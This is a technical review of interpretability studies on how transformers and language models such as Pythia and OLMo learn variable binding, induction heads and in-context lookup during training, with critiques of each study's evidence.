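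A closer comparison is structural grokking, which *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023) found in transformers trained on sentences. Their accuracy on sentences with new structures kept improving long after accuracy on familiar ones had levelled off. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) explains that the model moves from a simple rule based on word order to one based on the sentence's hierarchy, and that both rules work on sentences like those in training. Li and Webb's models also seem to have replaced one working solution with another, although the evidence for the second comes from an internal intervention, not from better accuracy on a new kind of prompt.

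It is unclear what drives the change once the loss is low. Li and Webb suggest that pressure towards a more compact solution eventually causes it. Weight decay is a common source of such pressure, but they trained without it. They did use dropout, which randomly switches off a tenth of certain activations during training. This might favor one solution over the other, but they did not test whether it does.

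Model size also affected the delay. With a vocabulary of 50, the standard 12-layer model had a flip rate of 0% when its accuracy converged, and the flip rate rose only after about 6.5 times as many training steps. A model with two layers and about half a million parameters, trained on the same task with the same vocabulary, had a flip rate of 96.2% as soon as its accuracy converged, though it took longer to learn the task. Li and Webb think it was too small for the statistical solution. The difference between the models is striking because the paper puts data ahead of architecture.

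### What the tags in the pair task encode

The flip rate in the pair task was 100% when any token could be an entity or an attribute, but 44% when each token could be only one of the two. It was 23% with a vocabulary of five and at or near 100% with all larger vocabularies.

Memorization could explain the result for five tokens. There are at most 800 different prompts, even if entities and attributes can share tokens, and a transformer of this size could memorize them all. The intervention is also less reliable with five tokens, because its averages come from only two or three entities.

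The drop to 44% needs a different explanation from the one in the ABA/ABB task, because restricting tokens to fixed roles offers no similar shortcut. Knowing that a token is always an entity doesn't reveal which of the two attributes is correct. If Li and Webb also measured these flips on prompts with reversed roles, part of the drop may simply come from putting attributes where the training data had only entities. Fixed roles are common in ordinary text, where "Ann" is usually a person and "pie" a food, but a model still has to look up who loves what.

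Li and Webb interpret the high flip rates as evidence of binding IDs, the abstract tags that Feng and Steinhardt reported in large language models. But the pair task doesn't require tags. It has the same form as the item-label prompts for which Reddy and Muşat et al. found induction heads. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) also found an induction circuit on such prompts, and the circuit formed in a single phase of learning.

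But an induction head of this kind would probably produce few flips. Its query vector at the last token depends on which entity the question names. The average of this vector over many random entities should be nearly the same whether the question is about the first or the second pair, so swapping the two averages would change little. A flip rate of 100% suggests that the model used something else, though that could simply be the pair's place in the list.

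In the appendix, Li and Webb compared prompts such as `k a j b k` and `j b k a k`, where k and j are entities and a and b their attributes. The answer to both is a, but k is in the first pair of one prompt and the second pair of the other. They copied the output of individual attention heads at the last token from the first prompt into the second. The two heads with the strongest effect, both in the first layer, pushed the answer towards b, the attribute of the first pair in the second prompt. If these heads had passed on the identity of k, or a tag that stayed with k's pair, the answer would have remained a.

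Li and Webb also compared the outputs of these heads on 40 prompts. The outputs were similar when the questions were about pairs in the same place, even if the tokens differed. These results show that the heads don't merely pass on the identity of the queried token. The heads could still be using the pair's position, because the two supposed tags always coincide with first and second place. Positional retrieval would also produce the patching result.

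A simple positional circuit could explain all of these findings. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each absolute position, and in this task the entities are always the first and third tokens. A head in the first layer could attend from the queried entity to its earlier occurrence and copy that position. Later heads could then fetch the attribute from the second or fourth token. In the paper, the heads that retrieve the attribute are mostly in layers 2 to 6, counting from 0, which is consistent with this order. Such a circuit would resemble the positional circuit that Buzeta and colleagues found in their text-only models.

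The form of the prompts may have encouraged such a circuit. Li and Webb always used the same five positions, whereas Reddy placed each sequence at a random offset among 65 positions, to encourage a mechanism that does not depend on absolute position, and found an induction head. Varying the offset and the distance between the members of a pair would show whether Li and Webb's model still developed the same tags. Another test would be to move the vectors of one pair to other positions, as Feng and Steinhardt did in large models, and check whether the two members stayed linked.

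The ABA/ABB task has the same ambiguity, because the A token always comes first in its triple and the B token second. The signal that Li and Webb swap could therefore mean "answer with the fourth token" or "answer with the fifth token". Such a signal would still be abstract in that it works for any tokens, but it would not show that a model represents roles independently of position.

### Whether the architecture matters

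Li and Webb conclude that data diversity, not architecture, is the main driver of symbolic mechanisms. Their evidence about architecture comes from several modified models, all trained on the ABA/ABB task with 10,000 tokens. In one transformer, the MLPs had separate weights for each position. In another, each layer used the same matrix for queries, keys and values. Both had flip rates of 100%, like the standard transformer. In a third, a small neural network replaced the dot product for computing attention scores, and the flip rate averaged about 90%, with more variation between runs.

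They also trained a plain MLP with no attention. It received the vectors of all the tokens joined into one vector, which it passed through four blocks of ordinary layers. All five runs had a flip rate of 100%, although the MLP needed about 40,000 steps to reach its best accuracy and the transformer about 20,000. Restricting tokens to one role lowered the flip rate in the MLP much as it did in the transformer. A larger MLP, with eight blocks, also reached 100% on the pair task.

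So attention isn't necessary for a high flip rate in these tasks. But the fixed positions make the tasks unusually easy for an MLP. The third token of an ABA/ABB prompt always enters through the same inputs, so the MLP can learn to compare it with the first two, without searching for them, and then pass on the fourth or fifth token. If the pairs could appear anywhere in a long text, an MLP of this kind would have to learn the comparison separately for many arrangements, whereas an attention head can apply the same match at every position.

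The intervention is also less specific in the MLP. In the transformer, Li and Webb changed only the vector at the third token. The MLP has a single vector for the whole prompt, and they changed all of it at every block. A flip in the MLP shows that a general shift can switch the rule, but not that the MLP stores a role at the third token. Equal flip rates therefore don't mean the two networks have the same mechanism. Li and Webb acknowledge that they don't know how the MLP's mechanism works.

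They also compared most of the architectures on data so varied that the standard transformer already reached 100%. Architecture could matter more when the data are only just varied enough, as the difference between the two-layer and 12-layer transformers suggests. Training each architecture with vocabularies between 50 and 500 would test this better.

Earlier experiments found that architecture also matters. When Chan and colleagues replaced the transformer with recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, none learned in-context lookup, even with the same number of parameters and the same bursty data. *Is attention required for ICL?* (2023) later compared a wide range of architectures and showed that many could learn simple in-context tasks, with varying success, according to Tong and Pehlevan (2024) in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*.

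Tong and Pehlevan trained MLPs on a version of Reddy's task and found that they did about as well as transformers with the same amount of computation. Both switched from memorized answers to lookup as the number of classes grew, but the MLPs needed somewhat more classes to switch. In a separate regression task, where the model had to infer a linear rule from examples, the plain MLP failed once the prompt contained more than 26 examples, while the transformer stayed close to the lowest possible error at most prompt lengths.

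The strongest evidence that architecture matters concerns tokens that never appeared in training. In *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023) proved that fully connected networks (MLPs) cannot generalize to unseen symbols on tasks such as judging whether two symbols are the same, however much training data they get. For such a network, a new pair CC is no more similar to the training pair AA than to AB, because it shares no symbol with either.

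For transformers, they proved that with high probability the error on unseen symbols is at most

C √(log(1/δ) / n) + C √(1/ρ)

where n is the number of training examples, δ sets how small the chance of exceeding this limit should be, C is a constant and ρ measures the diversity of the data. If a model has to classify triples as ABA or ABB, and all V tokens are equally common, ρ is V/2. Increasing the vocabulary from 50 to 5,000 then reduces √(1/ρ) from 0.2 to 0.02. This agrees with Li and Webb's finding that a larger vocabulary helps, although the proof applies to a one-layer transformer that trains only its output weights and answers with a number.

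Tong and Pehlevan dispute the negative result for MLPs, reporting that an ordinary MLP solved a task the result implies it could not. In their main experiments, though, the items are points in a continuous space, so a new item can be close to familiar ones, whereas a new token's vector is arbitrary and untrained.

Li and Webb's test prompts combine tokens from the training vocabulary in new ways, so their results are consistent with the proof. Their transformers might have failed on entirely new tokens, because both tasks require the model to output a token from the prompt. Boix-Adserà and colleagues also proved that transformers with large embeddings fail to learn to copy a symbol they have never seen.

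Boix-Adserà and colleagues then gave each attention head one extra trainable parameter that helps it detect when two tokens are identical. On several tasks of this kind, the modified transformers needed about a tenth as much training data. The amount of data a model needs to learn an abstract rule therefore depends partly on its architecture.

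## How binding develops when a task also needs a second computation

In most of the tasks discussed so far, the value the model looks up is the answer. When a program adds two variables, the model has to look up both values and then add them. The trained model does the lookup before the addition, but it doesn't necessarily learn to do them in that order.

### A circuit that looks up two numbers and adds them

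Exoo and colleagues used a task that combines looking up values for 12 variables with addition modulo 59, where sums start again from zero at 59. The first 12 of each prompt's 16 tokens contain assignments and padding, and the last four are a plus sign, the two operands and an equals sign. Each operand can be a number or a variable, so the model has to look up zero, one or two values.

When a model processes the prompt `a 3 b 5 + a b =`, without padding, the 3 receives a copy of a in layer 1 and the 5 receives a copy of b, as in the ordinary lookup circuit. In the same layer, the equals sign attends to both operands and receives copies of their names. In layer 2, it matches these names against the copies stored at the 3 and the 5, attends to both numbers, and receives a mixture of their vectors.

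The layer-1 head selects the token just before each number, but it is not a pure previous-token head. Its match scores are higher for variables than for other tokens and generally rise towards the right, which picks out the previous token only because the format always puts a variable there.

The MLP then receives roughly the sum of two vectors, one for each number. To check that this is enough, the researchers fed such sums directly into the MLP and the output weights, and got the right answer for 99.94% of all pairs of numbers. The vector before the MLP was also nearly the same whether a prompt stated the numbers directly or gave them through variables, so the model uses one addition circuit for both kinds of prompt. A plain sum doesn't record which number came first, which doesn't matter for addition but would for subtraction.

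The MLP adds by means of waves, known as Fourier features. For the numbers n and m, the input to a neuron has the form

h = cos(2πkn/N + α) + cos(2πkm/N + β)

where N is the modulus, k is the neuron's frequency, and α and β are fixed shifts. Each number becomes an angle on a circle, like an hour on a clock. The paper illustrates the close match to this formula with one of the 512 neurons.

Squaring h produces a product of two cosines, and 2 cos A cos B = cos(A + B) + cos(A − B). The angle A + B belongs to the sum n + m, and full turns of the circle drop out, just as multiples of N do in modular addition. The output weights compare this angle with that of every possible answer. Over many frequencies, the contributions to most wrong answers cancel. In the idealized network that Exoo and colleagues use in their theory, the score of a candidate c is

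M(c) = 2·[c = n + m] + [c = 2n] + [c = 2m]

where each bracket is 1 if the equation holds modulo N and 0 if not. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the correct answer, 1, scores 2. The candidates 6 (3 + 3) and 3 (5 + 5) score 1 each, and the rest score 0.

### Addition forms before the lookup

In the first 5,000 training steps, the model learned to add numbers written directly in the sum. Towards the end of this phase, a probe could use the vector at a number's position to identify the variable with that value in about 80% of cases. But the model still did poorly on sums with variables.

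Accuracy on those sums jumped between steps 5,300 and 5,400. Just before the jump, in prompts with one variable, the equals sign attended in layer 1 only to the operand that was a number. The layer-2 match between identical variable names was also weak. Just after the jump, the equals sign attended to both operands and the match was strong. The two changes happened so close together that the checkpoints don't show which came first.

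Until step 14,500, the lookup still failed when b was the second operand, a placement that the training data left out. (The paper is inconsistent here, since its description of the data excludes b as the first operand, not the second.) The equals sign attended too weakly to b in layer 1, so layer 2 could not find b's number. This problem disappeared by step 16,000. A second run had the same two jumps at different times, but its late difficulty was with k as the first operand. A lookup circuit can therefore work on nearly all familiar prompts long before it works equally well for every variable.

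The training data may explain why addition came first. Every prompt requires a sum, but some require no lookup, so the model can practise addition separately. A lookup without addition would almost never give the right answer. The researchers varied the number of two-variable prompts and found that the model needed about one for every five prompts with no variables. They did not remove the prompts with no variables. Doing so would show whether addition has to form first or does so only when the data allow it.

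### Why a finished addition circuit helps the lookup to form

Once the MLP can add, it provides a training signal for finding the right number. Suppose b is 5 and the model has to compute 3 + b modulo 7. At first, the equals sign attends mostly to the 3, which it can read directly. If it attends slightly more to the 5, the MLP's score for 1, the correct answer, goes up. If it attends more to an unrelated 2, the score for 5 goes up instead. Gradient descent can therefore adjust the attention without also having to learn addition.

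Exoo and colleagues proved a version of this for a simplified model. They assume that the addition circuit and all the first-layer copies are already in place, and that layer 2 attends to the operands. One gradient step on prompts with a single variable then adds to the layer-2 matching weights a term of the form

W = Σᵥ cᵥ (cᵥ + p)ᵀ

where cᵥ is the first-layer copy of variable v, p is the position vector of the equals sign, and the sum runs over all variables. The query at the equals sign contains c_b and p. With unit-length, orthogonal vectors, the number assigned to b therefore scores 2, while a number assigned to any other variable scores 1. The correct number gets about 2.7 times as much attention as each distractor, which is a useful start but far from a clean lookup. Further steps on prompts with several assignments should weaken the attention to distractors, according to the paper.

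The strength of this signal depends on the product of two attention weights, one on the operand that the model already reads and one on the number it has yet to find. The signal would vanish if either weight were zero. A similar product caused the plateau in the toy model of the two-step lookup.

The theorem covers only part of the model's training. It assumes that the equals sign already has a copy of b's name, but in the experiment this copy became reliable only during the jump. It also requires many more tokens in the prompt than variables, whereas the experiment used 16 tokens and 12 variables. The proof shows that addition can guide the lookup, but it doesn't establish that this caused the jump in the experiment.

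### Recalling a sequence from its label

Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, replaced addition with the prediction of a moving point. Each sequence begins with a random vector of five numbers and follows the rule

xᵢ₊₁ = U xᵢ

where U is a random matrix that changes the vector's direction but not its length. Six observations are enough to determine U. Each prompt interleaves segments of several sequences, and every segment begins and ends with labels for its sequence. When a sequence returns, it continues from where it stopped. The labels are redrawn for each prompt.

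In the main test, the context contains up to 19 sequences of ten observations each, followed by the opening label of one of them and that sequence's continuation. The model has to retrieve information from the context to predict the continuation. For the first observation after the label, it has to use the label, because nothing else identifies the sequence. From the second observation on, it can instead work out which earlier sequence would have led to the vector it has just seen.

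In a 12-layer transformer with 2.42 million parameters, the second and later predictions after a label improved well before the first. The first prediction stayed poor until about 15 million training examples when the context had one sequence, and about 25 million when it had five. The delay with one sequence is surprising because the model has no other sequence to confuse it with, but it still has to learn that a familiar label means resuming the sequence. After a new label, the first observation is random, so the best guess is zero.

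To find out which predictions used the label, the researchers replaced it with the label of another sequence in the context. The error on the first prediction then rose at the stage of training where it normally falls, while the later predictions hardly changed. In another test, the vector just after the label was the same for all sequences in the context, so it could not identify the sequence. With two sequences, the error on the second prediction was near 1, compared with about 0.01 in the ordinary test. The label was enough to identify the sequence, but the model did not use it well enough for this prediction.

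In a third test, the researchers used a label that had not appeared in the prompt. Early in training, the model ignored this label from the second prediction on. After about 30 million training examples, shortly after it had learned to recall sequences by label, it began to treat the continuation more like a new sequence, and its errors rose sharply. The label therefore influences the later predictions, even though it doesn't help the model select the right sequence for them.

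The researchers also searched for small circuits by removing as many connections as they could while keeping one of the two predictions accurate.

| Connections kept | Squared error, first prediction | Squared error, second prediction |
|---|---|---|
| All 32,936 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| 200, selected for the first prediction | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| 40, selected for the second prediction | 0.32 | 0.02 |

The two small circuits have no connections in common. This is good evidence that the model doesn't use one mechanism for both predictions, but it doesn't prove that nothing is shared. Each circuit has about five times the full model's error on its own prediction, so the removed connections also contribute to those predictions. The search also used a model from an earlier training run and only one arrangement of five sequences.

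If the circuits are separate, we need to explain why the first prediction after a sequence resumes doesn't need the other circuit, since it also involves applying U. One possible explanation is that the model has already applied U. At the last observation of a segment, nothing in the context signals the coming interruption, so the model predicts the next observation as usual. That prediction is exactly the vector required when the sequence later resumes, so a lookup by label could fetch it without applying U again. This would explain why the lookup becomes useful only after the model can predict sequences, and why its accuracy barely depends on how many sequences the context contains. Daniels and colleagues did not test this explanation.

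They suggest that an early mechanism that works for most predictions lowers the loss, which weakens the training signal for a better one. The first prediction after a label is an exception because the early mechanism has no information to use there. The line-1 shortcut in Wu and colleagues' model may have had a similar effect.

The researchers compared four model sizes, from 212,000 to 10.7 million parameters. Larger models learned to recall by label after fewer examples, but the example counts are harder to compare because the models also had different learning rates and batch sizes. All four models learned to recall by label at a similar overall loss, usually about 0.065. In all four, the second prediction began to improve earlier, at a loss slightly above 0.1.

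### The same order in a language model's checkpoints

To see whether the same gap appears in natural language, Daniels and colleagues tested checkpoints of the language model OLMo 2 7B. Each prompt contained two Spanish sentences with English translations, marked only with the labels X and Y, and then a new Spanish sentence to translate. Accuracy on the first token of the translation jumped at around 50,000 training steps. Before the jump, accuracy on the second token was higher than on the first, and it improved more gradually.

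The gap disappeared when the labels were "Spanish" and "English", so the model could evidently start a translation before it could infer Y's meaning from the examples. Replacing the final Y with an unfamiliar Z had no noticeable effect on the second token, so the model didn't seem to need the label once the translation had begun.

The result supports the order found in the small models, but it is weak evidence about binding because the label stands for a task the model has already learned, not an item that the prompt pairs with it. The second token may also be easier to predict because the first English word indicates that the text is continuing in English. The test used 100 prompts per checkpoint and no interventions on the model's activations, so it doesn't show whether OLMo has two separate circuits.

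### When no token has a fixed meaning

Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) found in *In-Context Algebra* that a form of lookup developed before most of the reasoning. They trained transformers on facts about groups. A group is a set whose elements combine in pairs to give another element of the set, as the hours on a clock do under addition. Each prompt contains up to 200 facts such as `qr=p`, which means that q combined with r gives p. The letters stand for different elements from one prompt to the next, so the model has to infer their meanings from the facts.

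A three-element group illustrates the strategies they tested. Let p, q and r act like 0, 1 and 2 in addition modulo 3, and let the query be `qr=`. If the prompt already contains `qr=p`, the model can copy the answer. It can also copy from `rq=p`, because order doesn't matter in this group. If the prompt contains neither fact, the model can use `qp=q` and `qq=r` to rule out q and r, since combining q with different elements must give different results, which leaves p. This is called cancellation. For the query `pr=`, the fact `pq=q` shows that p leaves other elements unchanged, so the answer is r. A final strategy, based on associativity, chains several facts together.

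Copying is binding with a key of two tokens, since the model has to find the position where q and r occurred together and retrieve the letter after the equals sign. One head in the last of the main model's four layers did most of the copying. Patching its output into a prompt without a matching fact raised the probability of the copied answer by 0.91 on average, while no other head had an effect above 0.08. The head copied wrong answers as readily as correct ones.

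Training built these abilities in the following order:

1. The model learned where equals signs and commas go.
2. It learned which letters belong to the same group, and it began to favor the two letters in the query as answers. This gave it about 50% accuracy on queries like `pr=`.
3. The loss dropped sharply as the model learned to copy exact facts, and then facts with the letters reversed.
4. It learned cancellation and the rule for elements like p, gradually and at about the same time.
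5. It began to solve some of the queries that require associativity, though it never mastered them. In the main tests, its accuracy on these was about 60%.

The strategies developed in a similar order across random seeds and model sizes, and larger models usually had shorter plateaus. A model with 256-dimensional vectors copied exact facts perfectly but scored only 61.3% on the general evaluation. Copying can therefore develop without the full set of later strategies.

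The later strategies may reuse parts of the copying mechanism. In the trained model, the copying head also helps answer queries like `pr=`. It attends to earlier facts about p and lowers p's score, while another head raises the scores of both queried letters, which leaves r as the answer. Todd and colleagues suggest that the model learns this rule and cancellation together because both involve ruling out wrong letters. But during training they tracked accuracy on each kind of query, not each head's role, so it is unknown whether the copying head took on its second role later.

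### Binding as part of the computation itself

*Circuit explained*, a peer-reviewed study by Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), describes a transformer in which the lookup and the second computation are closely intertwined. The question of which forms first assumes that they are separate. A typical prompt for this model gives the colours A=red, B=blue and D=pink, and the example `B S D = pink blue pink`, which defines S as a function that outputs the colour of the third token, then the first, then the third again. For `A S B`, the model should therefore answer blue, red, blue.

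In the example, the model labels each output colour with the place of the letter it came from, so pink is labelled "third". It labels each colour definition with the place of its letter in the question, so blue is also labelled "third", because B is the third token in `A S B`. The model then reads the places in the example one by one and, for each, outputs the colour with the same place in the question. The same places bind colours to letters and define what S does, so the model does not finish looking up the colours before applying S as a separate function.

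When the researchers swapped the places of the two letters inside the model, accuracy fell from 94% to 76%, and the model's scores shifted towards the colours expected after the swap. Other heads with similar roles probably limited the effect. Moving S to the front, as in `S A B`, reduced accuracy to chance, so the circuit depends heavily on the format. Tang and colleagues analysed only trained models, and it remains open whether the two uses of place form together.

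### Which part forms first

Arithmetic tasks without binding also show that the order of learning can differ from the order of execution. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), researchers trained 18 small transformers to calculate a ± b − c without showing them the intermediate result, a ± b. None developed an internal signal for this result before it could give the final answer. According to *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), transformers learn the digits of a sum from left to right, although carries move from right to left.

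In all three studies that followed training, the part that forms early lowers the loss by itself. Exoo and colleagues' task includes sums without variables, so addition is useful without a lookup. Daniels and colleagues' model can predict most observations without the labels. In Todd and colleagues' task, copying can answer about 90% of the queries at the end of a 200-fact prompt, so the lookup is useful early. This could explain why those parts form early, but none of the studies tested the explanation by changing which part is useful alone. Training on sums that always contain variables, or on algebra prompts with few facts to copy, would test it.

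The studies differ on whether binding develops before or after the other computation. It develops after addition in the first study and after most sequence prediction in the second, but before cancellation and the other inferences in the third. They also differ on how binding is connected to the other computation. In the first, variable lookup feeds numbers into an existing addition circuit. In the second, recall by label seems to form a largely separate route. In the third, the algebra model's fact-copying head also helps to rule out wrong answers.

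## When binding appears in the training of language models

The timing found in small transformers may not carry over to language models trained on ordinary text. Researchers can check by testing public checkpoints. Pythia, a family of open models released for this kind of study, has 154 checkpoints for each model size, from the untrained network to the end of training at 300 billion tokens. Each training step processes 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens, so by step 1,000 a model has processed about 2.1 billion.

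### When induction heads form

Induction heads were the first part of the lookup circuit that researchers traced to a specific period of language model training. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and measured how much each gained from extra context, using how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, this difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (units of loss based on natural logarithms) and stayed there. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the correct token about one and a half times the probability with the extra context. Induction heads formed during the same period, when the loss curve also had a visible bump. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

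To test whether the heads caused the gain, the researchers let each attention head blend the key vector at a position with the one before it. This gives a single layer's keys information about the previous token, which normally takes two layers. With this change, one-layer models also developed the ability, and deeper models developed it earlier. Removing induction heads from small models greatly reduced the gain from context, but the evidence for large models was only correlational. Apart from a few runs on other data, all the models saw the same tokens in the same order, so the matching points in training at which they developed the ability are not independent.

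The date depends on how training is set up. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, analysed 29 small models that they had trained with different settings and six Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. They took a head's attention to the token that followed an earlier match, and fitted the point where it starts to rise with

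N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

where N is the number of training tokens, B the number of sequences in each step and C the length of a sequence. Model size made no detectable difference. When the researchers fitted the formula to four fifths of the models and tested it on the rest, it explained between 77% and 93% of the variation. With Pythia's settings, it gives 0.8 to 0.9 billion tokens, or about step 400.

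According to this formula, doubling the sequence length cuts the number of steps by about a third but raises the number of tokens by about 30%. Zucchet and colleagues found that longer lists delay lookup. The two results are compatible because a longer stretch of ordinary text contains more repeated word pairs to learn from, while a longer list of random pairs mainly adds distractors.

Aoyama and colleagues also generated artificial text to test how much repetition induction heads need to form. They varied how often a token reappears in the same context and how reliably the same token follows it again. When 10% of tokens were repeats, induction heads formed if the same token followed at least 30% of the time, but not at 10% or 20%. Repeated names and phrases in ordinary text could therefore provide the training signal without an explicit lookup task.

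Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, tracked individual heads in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which uses about one billion of its seven billion parameters for each token. The test sequences are random tokens in which a pair A B occurs once and A later appears again. A head passes if it attends to B at least 50 times as much as to a typical other position. For the Pythia head that was strongest at the end of training, this ratio rose from 3.9 after 1.1 billion tokens to 172 after 6.3 billion.

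The main series has no checkpoint in between, but a head in a separate calibration had a ratio of 125 at step 1,000. Together with the formula, this suggests that Pythia's induction heads started to form at around one billion tokens and that at least one was strong by two billion. The dates for the other models are less precise. OLMoE already had induction heads at its first public checkpoint, after 20 billion tokens. The paper also gives dates that differ by a factor of five or more for when the first head passed in Pythia and OLMo.

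The heads that pass the test change a great deal after that, so an induction head in a finished model need not be one of those that formed first. In each of the three models, only about a third of the heads that passed either at first or at the end of training passed at both points. Some of the early heads in Pythia later attended mostly to the first token of the text, and removing them then made no difference to copying. An early head in OLMoE also stopped passing, but removing it still lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points, a large loss given that the models' accuracy on the test was only 4% to 5% at the end of training. This head had switched to finding the earlier occurrence of the current token, which Xu considers another step of the same copying process. These results come from one training run per model, so other runs may lose and gain different heads.

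### Six pairs in the Pythia checkpoints

Copying a repeated sequence is easier than picking one pair out of a list. The main evidence on lists comes from *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, in which Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) tested Pythia checkpoints with the lists of entities and obligations that they and a colleague had used on fully trained models. The query has the form "The task for e is:", where e is one of the entities. With six pairs, a model that picks at random from the listed obligations is right 16.7% of the time, compared with 4% if it picks from the full pool of 25.

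The researchers trained linear probes to read the correct obligation from the residual stream at the last token, in a fixed middle layer. They then calculated the rank correlation between probe accuracy and training step, which is +1 if accuracy rises from each checkpoint to the next.

| Pythia size | Checkpoints | Rank correlation | Probe accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 9 | −0.24 | near the 16.7% baseline |
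| 410M | 10 | +0.47 | near the 16.7% baseline |
| 1B | 14 | +0.89 | 65–71% |
| 1.4B | 7 | +1.00 | 65–71% |
| 6.9B | 7 | +0.96 | 65–71% |

The correlations for the two smallest models are not statistically significant. The researchers left out the 2.8B model because some of its public checkpoints contain duplicate weights.

Probe accuracy also rose in OLMo-2 models with 1 and 13 billion parameters, to 2.33 and 1.58 times the baseline. But the release doesn't include the code that produced these probes, so readers can't check how the researchers chose the layer or built the prompts. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the measurements end at 34 billion tokens and show no clear trend.

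The models' own answers improved much less. Pythia 1.4B answered 19% of prompts correctly at step 1,000, 25.5% at step 8,000 and 32.3% at the end of training. The 6.9B model improved from 20.1% at step 8,000 to 32.1% at the end of training.

Ordinary induction heads could explain why accuracy starts near 17%, or about one in six. The query ends in a colon, and each of the six listed obligations also follows a colon. An induction head that attends to what came after earlier colons would match all six equally well, so the model could choose among the obligations but would also need to use the entity's name to identify the right one. This is an inference from the prompt format, as Ravulapalli and Chadha did not examine individual attention heads.

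### What a correct probe shows about a wrong answer

Late in training, probes often succeeded where the model failed. On one set of 400 prompts, Pythia 1.4B made 330 errors at step 1,000, and the probe was right on 75 of them. At the end of training, the model made 272 errors, and the probe was right on 225. The model may be finding the right pair and then losing the information at its output stage, but these results alone don't show that.

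Ravulapalli and Chadha give a counterexample. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the model always gives the first a score of 0. It gives the second a score of −2 when the first answer is correct and −1 when the second is correct. The model always chooses the first answer, so it is wrong whenever the second is correct. A probe of its internal state could identify the correct answer in all of these cases, but so could anyone who looked at the second score, because the output stage has kept the information and only ranked the answers badly.

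In general,

H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ)

where H is the remaining uncertainty about the correct answer Z, given the final internal vector R, the candidates' scores S, or only the chosen answer Ẑ. Uncertainty can't decrease from one stage to the next because the model computes the scores from the vector and the answer from the scores. Comparing a probe with the model's answer skips the middle stage. To find out whether the output stage loses information, researchers have to compare a decoder of the vector with a decoder of the scores.

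They made this comparison in Pythia 1.4B, with differently worded prompts for training and testing. On the final checkpoint's errors, the decoder that used the vector got 14.0% right and the one that used the scores got 18.1%, which is not a detectable difference. Both are close to the accuracy of picking at random from the list, so this is a weak test and doesn't show that the scores contain everything in the vector. It covers one trained model and one test wording, with 20 training examples for each obligation.

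The scores did improve. The correct obligation ranked second in 12 of 232 errors at step 1,000 and in 43 of 193 at the end. In the median error, the winning answer was about 19 times as probable as the correct one at step 1,000 and about five times as probable at the end. Some progress in binding therefore doesn't show up in accuracy, which counts only the top answer.

### Why steering works better late in training

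The researchers also applied their earlier error-correction method at each checkpoint. They pushed the vector at a chosen layer towards the answer that the probe had decoded, unless the model already gave that answer. In Pythia 1.4B, the method corrected 1.9% of errors early in training and 66.8% at the end. A push of the same size in a wrong direction corrected 7.7% at the end. In the 6.9B model, the correction rate rose from 15.8% to 51.1%.

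Steering can also make correct answers wrong. Across all prompts, it lowered the 1.4B model's accuracy from 25.5% to 23.8% at step 8,000, but raised it from 32.3% to 75.3% at the end of training. For the 6.9B model, it made little difference at step 8,000 and raised accuracy from 32.1% to 59.7% at the end of training.

The growing benefit could mean that the probe gets better at finding the right answer or that the model gets better at responding to the push. As a comparison, Ravulapalli and Chadha steered towards the known correct answer. This table shows how many of Pythia 1.4B's errors each method repaired:

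| Step | Errors | Correct answer as target | Probe's answer as target | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |

By step 8,000, the model already responded well to a correct target. The researchers don't establish how much of the later growth comes from the probe, but their counts give a minimum for how often it was wrong. When the probe is right, its target is the correct one, so the two targets can differ in effect only where the probe is wrong. At step 8,000, the correct target repaired 183 more errors than the probe's target, so the probe was wrong on at least 183 of the 298. At the end, it was wrong on at least 67 of 271. Better probe targets therefore probably account for most of the growth after step 8,000.

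The 6.9B model seems to differ. Even with the correct target, steering repaired only 98 of 214 errors at step 8,000, compared with 159 of 182 at the end of training, so the model's response to steering probably improved as well. Comparisons between checkpoints are uncertain in both models because the researchers chose the steering layer separately for each checkpoint. The near-total failure at step 1,000 is also hard to interpret because the probe's weights define the steering direction, so a poor probe could make steering fail even with the correct target.

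### How much later than induction heads

Converting the steps to tokens allows a rough comparison:

| Pythia step | Tokens | Induction heads | Six-pair task, Pythia 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 400 | 0.8–0.9 billion | begin to form, by the formula | not reported |
| 1,000 | 2.1 billion | at least one strong head in Pythia 1B | 19% correct |
| 8,000 | 17 billion | several in Pythia 1B | 25.5% correct |
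| 143,000 | 300 billion | several, partly different heads | 32.3% correct |

Induction heads seem to form first. After more than 100 times as much training, models still did not reliably answer questions about six pairs. This order is an inference from separate studies that used different model sizes and prompts. The comparison is more reasonable because the formula does not depend on model size, but nobody has measured both abilities in the same checkpoints. Daniels and colleagues found that recall by label rose sharply at around 50,000 steps in OLMo 2 7B, which also suggests that some uses of context develop late.

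The length of the delay depends on the number of pairs. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) measured the smallest number of pairs at which a model's recall falls below the midpoint between chance and its accuracy with one pair. For fully trained Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, this number was between three and six, so a test with six pairs puts them at or beyond their limit. Pythia might become accurate much earlier in training with one or two pairs, and repeating the checkpoint test with lists that short would show when.

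Small transformers trained directly on the task provide some evidence that longer lists take longer to learn. In two separate implementations, the median number of steps until the ability formed grew as K^2.58 and K^2.12, where K is the number of pairs, close to the K^2.25 that Zucchet and colleagues found. If language models followed the same pattern, learning to handle six pairs would take 10 to 17 times as many steps as learning to handle two. But these medians leave out runs in which the ability never formed, and Ravulapalli and Chadha warn against applying them to pretraining.

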